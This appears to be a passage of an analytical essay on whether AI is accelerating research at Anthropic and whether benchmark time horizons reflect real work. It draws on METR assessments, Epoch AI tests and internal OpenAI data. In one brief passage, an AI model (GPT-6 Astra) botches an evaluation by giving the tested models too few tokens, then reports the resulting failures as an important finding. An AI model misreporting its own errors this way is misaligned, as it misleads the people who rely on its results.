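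- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress. Research also needs compute to test ideas.
- Early claims that the model had made major discoveries shrank when the company looked into them. In some cases, the model had carried out an approach that a person specified.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic kept the details secret, so the public can't judge that evidence. The fourth reason is weaker than it looks because the company followed up only on claims that the model had done something impressive, and didn't search equally hard for contributions that nobody had noticed.

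The argument from timing is stronger. An early version of Mythos Preview first became available inside Anthropic on February 24, six weeks before the announcement, which left little time for it to speed up its own development. But Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could still have sped it up.

### A jump or a new slope

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only about 1 point above the old line, within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 wasn't included in the slope calculation because it scored lower than Mythos Preview.

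If better research methods had sped up all of Anthropic's work by early 2026, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. Its score was ordinary, which fits better with a cause specific to Mythos Preview, such as its size. That score is weak evidence of how much Mythos Preview would speed up later research, because work on Opus 4.7 was probably well advanced before anyone could use Mythos Preview.

A one-off jump raises a curve by a fixed amount without changing its slope, while after a lasting change in slope, the gap between the curve and its old trend keeps growing. The table shows how far above the old trend of 13.6 points a year later models would score in three cases, all of which match Mythos Preview's score in April 2026.

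| Type of change | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump only | 5.8 points | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| Jump, then a slope 1.6 times as steep | 5.8 points | 9.9 points | 14.0 points |
| No jump, slope doubled in November 2025 | 5.8 points | 12.6 points | 19.4 points |

In April, nobody could have told these cases apart by their scores, and Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know whether the new trend would continue. By October, the first case was easy to distinguish from the third, but the other two differed by less than 3 points.

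### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The later data come from METR's November 2026 assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records over eleven weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of model improvement had roughly doubled, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 was also plausible. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

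The main public evidence is again AECI. Scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyze the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's later gains. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would distort the comparison between developers.

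The explanation for a steeper curve depends heavily on which models the chart includes. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone can fit an explanation in which Mythos caused a jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation hard to maintain. An earlier estimate, made without the latest internal models, put the ratio at about 1.7.

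The chart also looks different without its trend lines, which dprkay removed out of concern that they pushed readers toward one interpretation. The curve still bends in dprkay's fits that include a jump, but less sharply. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. dprkay also mentions that the bend could be pure noise, since the error bars are large.

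METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is a little puzzling because Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.7. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the usual trend for compute while Opus 4.7 was well below it. Compute would then explain the gap between the two models but not the change in the long-run slope.

### How much of the acceleration METR credits to AI

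METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the contributions add up, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, the same 80 percent share means AI adds about a quarter of the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other factors probably played a larger role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

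Readers can't check this judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also warns that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. One researcher quoted by METR names a preferred explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

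METR's access makes its conclusion more credible than an outsider's reading of the same chart, and METR took no payment from Anthropic. But Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, and METR recognizes that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions.

Small differences in the estimate matter because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its companion *Review of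 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra checks the claim by calculating how much AI must help researchers for overall progress to become twice as fast. In this calculation, progress comes from training compute, which grows at a rate k, and from better methods, which act like extra compute and grow at a rate s. If total growth doubles while compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve at a rate of 2(s + k) − k, or 2s + k, which is 2 + k/s times their old rate. That multiple is 3 if compute and methods used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as methods.

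Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, doubling labor alone multiplies research output by only the square root of two, so labor has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that methods improve two to three times as fast as before, which requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find, as in the feedback equation. Anthropic staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

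The match is less reassuring given Anthropic's estimate in April that doubling its progress would take about a 40-fold increase in productivity, roughly ten times the fourfold increase that staff reported. By that estimate, even a 12-fold increase would not be enough. Either Anthropic was too pessimistic about the value of extra labor, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

Staff estimates are weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

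### What a steady curve can rule out

AI can contribute a lot to a company's progress without changing the slope of its curve. Suppose a company used to gain 14 index points a year from human research, but easy ideas are running out and people now add only 10. If AI contributes the other 4, the slope stays the same even though AI accounts for more than a quarter of current progress.

Anthropic treats a curve without acceleration as good evidence that AI isn't speeding up progress, but this inference works only if the other sources of progress have held steady. Such a curve therefore counts against a large net speed-up, but not against a large contribution from AI.

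### Evidence from outside benchmarks

To credit AI with accelerating a company's progress, researchers have to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI. That requires records of everything else that changed, especially staffing and the compute used for training and experiments. Hiring is a serious alternative explanation at Anthropic. dprkay found that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, and that one of them considered it the biggest factor.

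A company could retrain small models with its methods from different dates and measure how much compute each one needs to reach the same loss. This would show how fast the methods are improving without relying on benchmark scores. Records of whether people or AI proposed, built and tested each change could then show whether AI's contribution rose before progress sped up. An experiment that randomly gave some teams an older AI model for a few months would provide stronger evidence, but a company competing with rivals has little reason to slow down its own staff.

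The available measures of output are only partly convincing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from a similar figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it. Kwa's estimate is also well below the roughly tenfold increase in Cotra's, though it is a lower bound and covers only coding.

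Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish the share of AI research that AI performs and how they allocate their compute. Both would help explain why a curve has steepened, especially if outsiders could verify them. But Bot Mutiny reports that during METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

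Researchers can check public records of discoveries without a company's permission. In August 2026, METR published a study of whether language models had raised the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Discoveries of better algorithms are the most relevant to AI research, but even a clear rise in them could come from more people using AI or from larger budgets.

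## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A typing test, for example, is a valid measure of typing speed but a poor measure of writing skill. Similarly, AI systems with higher benchmark scores may not be better at the jobs people want done. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* starts from this problem and offers the time horizon as a way to relate test results to human work. But METR calculates the horizon from benchmark tasks too, so a longer horizon may not mean better performance on those jobs either.

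### Level and slope

AI systems can be less capable of real work today than their benchmark scores suggest. The slope of a benchmark curve can also be misleading, because scores can improve faster or more slowly than real work does.

Let B be the time horizon on a benchmark, R the time horizon on real work, and g the gap between them, B/R. Then

log R = log B − log g

The real-work horizon R equals the benchmark horizon B divided by g, the ratio between them, so the growth rate of R is the growth rate of B minus the growth rate of g. If g is constant, R grows exactly as fast as B. For example, if the benchmark horizon is 40 hours and doubles every four months, and the real-work horizon is 4 hours, then g is 10. As long as g stays at 10, the real-work horizon also doubles every four months.

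| Horizon | Now | In one year | In two years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours | 4 months |
| Real work, if the gap stays tenfold | 4 hours | 32 hours | 256 hours | 4 months |
| Real work, if the gap doubles every year | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours | 6 months |

A constant gap works like a delay. In this example, a tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so AI systems reach any given horizon on real work about 13 months after they reach it on the benchmark. The delay matters a lot to an employer who wants to hand over a job today, but much less to someone forecasting the next decade. A widening gap is worse for forecasters because their error grows every year.

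### The limits METR reports

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary jobs. The tasks are self-contained and a program can check the results, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In its FAQ, METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. AI agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

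Developers can also train models on any task that a program can grade. METR could therefore avoid overstating real-world performance only by building more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies use in training, which METR describes as hard in its note on limitations.

The same note reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR also compared nine benchmarks in fields including science, robotics and self-driving, and found that horizons varied greatly between fields but improved at generally similar rates. This is encouraging for forecasters, although it shows only that the rate of improvement carries over from one benchmark to another.

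In some kinds of work, a task's length may not predict whether AI can do it. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate and a job's price, which should roughly track an engineer's hours. METR does not explain this result in its note.

### The dispute over human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that these problems make METR's chart almost worthless. METR had rated its tasks on 16 "messiness factors", features of real work such as limited resources and mistakes with serious consequences. No model in the original data succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

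Witkin's most serious objection is about the human completion times. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more if they took longer. It also offered bonuses for speed and success, but only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus. METR reviewed 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, many people spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

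METR also gave some problems from its own code to both contractors and its engineers. The engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the contractors. If that ratio held for every task, a horizon of 40 contractor hours would be 2.2 to 8 hours of work for someone who knew the project.

Witkin argues that these errors could distort the chart's slope as well as its level, though the chart's defenders often reply that only the level changes. An expert may save far more time on a long task than on one that already takes a few seconds. METR's scale would then overstate the length of long tasks more than short ones, making progress look too fast. Leaked answers could also raise scores unevenly. Of the 35 groups of related tasks that Witkin could check, 11 had public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public.

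METR did not comment for Witkin's article, but its January 2026 note addresses many of the same points. In it, METR concedes that top engineers would be faster than the contractors. It still defends the slope, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the doubling time.

A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the shortest times are right and the longest are three times too long, the true range is 11.7 doublings, and an estimated doubling time of seven months should be corrected to 7.9 months. If the longest times are ten times too long, the corrected doubling time is 9.3 months. METR's defense therefore works well for the long-run trend unless the error is very large.

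This argument works less well for recent years. Suppose the threefold error builds up entirely between one-hour and 16-hour tasks. Horizons that appear to double four times over that range have really doubled only 2.4 times, so an apparent doubling time of four months should be 6.6 months. In its note, METR acknowledges this risk, which its researcher Tom Cunningham had pointed out. In the January 2026 task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

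The evidence suggests that the hours on the chart's vertical axis are a poor guide to what an experienced employee could delegate, and that the recent speed-up is less certain than it looks. But the long-run growth is hard to explain away, so Witkin's conclusion that the chart "cannot be saved" is too broad.

### Work that needs judgment

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgment, and time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months. The update's title, by Kinniment and colleagues, acknowledges that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

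In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

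These results are evidence that models' judgment is at a low level, but they don't show how fast it is improving. A count of useful designs stays at zero until a model produces its first one, even if the designs are steadily getting better. METR would need graded scores for older and newer models to measure the rate of improvement.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its June release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On a more open-ended research task, though, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize.

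*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. The tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, require a model to gather context and use tools. Graders use a checklist of the standards that Epoch AI expects of employees, and a score of 100 percent means that the organization could safely automate the task. In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

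A score of 65 percent doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier standards first. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

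The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. For example, when asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 put too much information into its chart for it to be clear, while a human designer produced a simple one. The two models that led the ECI in November did not meet the employee standard in Hong's test, so even the highest index score doesn't mean a model can take over this work.

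Epoch AI's average is less suitable for measuring a slope because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Suppose a model scores 60 percent on each of ten tasks, then improves to 100 percent on one of them. Its average rises to 64 percent. If the testers then remove that task, the average falls back to 60 percent and the curve no longer shows the gain.

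The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on a fixed set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each system's work with a paid professional's and count it as a success if it is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5 percent to 15.8 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the increase took eight months, and gives the new rate as 16.1 percent.

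The level is still low but improving fast. It rose by 2 in log-odds, which is as large as a rise from 50 to 88 percent. Some of that gain may come from better tools, because the newer models ran in a stronger scaffold.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data on how AI agents perform for researchers inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates each ratio by dividing an 80 percent horizon from a benchmark or forecast by the 80 percent horizon in a company's own data. The benchmark horizons are estimated from ECI scores, not measured directly by METR.

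| Horizon being compared | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI-based estimate for the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI-based estimate for the frontier on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The bottom row implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Given those horizons, the top row implies benchmark horizons of 6 to 7 hours. The top row is the fairer comparison because the bottom row compares the companies' models with a stronger frontier, which makes its ratios about four times as large.

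Even a ratio of 33 is only about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, horizons on work inside OpenAI would be about 18 months behind those on the benchmark.

The two horizons also measure different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports success on tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken, leaving out those with uncertain outcomes. METR mostly uses timed human attempts and automatic tests, and the AI systems it tests work without human help.

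OpenAI's researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so the internal success rates are higher than they would be if the agents had worked alone. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may also raise them, if open-ended tasks are harder both to judge and to do.

Other differences make the agents look worse. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a task estimated at one hour may take one of METR's contractors many hours. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors, so this difference alone could explain much of a 33-fold gap.

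A comparison at 50 percent success supports this. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a 46 percent success rate on tasks that take people two to four hours. With METR's formula and β at 0.6, that implies a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes. METR estimates that the horizon for the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about a work week, or 18 times as long. This gap is near the top of the range that familiarity with the project could explain, though METR's comparison covered only its own code.

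Naam responds to three objections: the ECI may not be the best measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

The first objection affects every ECI-based ratio. If the horizon doubles 3.3 times while the ECI rises by 14 points, each point corresponds to a horizon about 18 percent longer. An error of 5 points would therefore change a ratio by a factor of 2.3. Anthropic's lead could affect the bottom row of the table, but not the top row, which compares each company's data with its own models.

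Impossible tasks could matter most. Suppose 15 percent of the tasks researchers delegate would fail whatever the agent did, perhaps because the researcher's idea can't work. To succeed on 80 percent of all tasks, the agent must succeed on 94 percent of the possible ones. With β at 0.6, this makes the 80 percent horizon ten times shorter, while the 50 percent horizon shrinks by a factor of only 1.8. If 20 percent of tasks were impossible, the agent couldn't reach an 80 percent success rate on tasks of any length. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its benchmark, but nobody can remove impossible tasks from a researcher's daily work.

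Naam's claim about slope would matter more for forecasts if it held up. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied, so the gap is widening. But four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend, and OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If they first delegated only the easiest one-hour tasks and later added harder ones, the success rate on one-hour tasks could stay flat while the agents improved.

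OpenAI found that success rates generally rose from January to July across several task lengths, so progress extended to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November document that Naam uses, also describes agents' performance as uneven. OpenAI could measure the rate of improvement properly by saving a sample of delegated tasks and giving the same ones to each new model.

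### Trials with working developers

In a 2025 randomized trial, METR also tested whether AI tools save experienced programmers time. Sixteen open-source developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and forbidden on others. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that the developers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use early-2025 models.

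Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a 50 percent horizon of about an hour. The two results are compatible. If a project's own developers are 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors, an hour-long METR task takes them 3 to 12 minutes, and they could easily spend longer than that writing instructions and checking the answer.

METR then began a larger trial. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists about 40 developers and around 300 completed tasks. In February 2026, METR concluded that newer AI models probably sped developers up, but that its method had become unreliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

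Measured time savings are biased downward when developers withhold tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose every task takes 100 minutes without AI, and AI cuts half of them to 50 minutes and does not change the rest. The true average saving is 25 percent. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to about 17 percent.

Developers had also started to run several agents at once. Someone who finishes two tasks in the same two hours has doubled their output, but the gain won't show up in a study that records two hours for each task. METR is therefore looking at other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

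Comparing the two trials can't show how fast AI's usefulness is growing, because the bias probably increased between them. METR's survey of 349 technical workers avoids the problem of withheld tasks, but it relies on the workers' own estimates. The median worker reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR advises skepticism about the size of that effect.

### Level, slope or neither

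The table classifies each study by what it can reveal about AI systems' ability to do real work on their own.

| Evidence | Bears on | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR's messy tasks and holistic scoring | Level | They show how much performance drops under more realistic conditions. |
| Witkin's criticism of human times | Level, and the recent slope | Errors in the longest times could exaggerate the latest growth. |
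| METR's comparison of nine benchmarks | Neither | All of the results come from benchmarks. |
| METR's judgment tasks | Level | The published results don't trace improvement over time. |
| Epoch AI's staff-work tests | Level | Tasks leave the set when models master them. |
| Remote Labor Index | Level and slope | The projects stayed the same, but the tools improved. |
| Naam's ratios | Level, and weakly slope | The trend covers four months of changing tasks. |
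| METR's developer trials and survey | Neither | They measure how much AI helps people, not what it can finish alone. |
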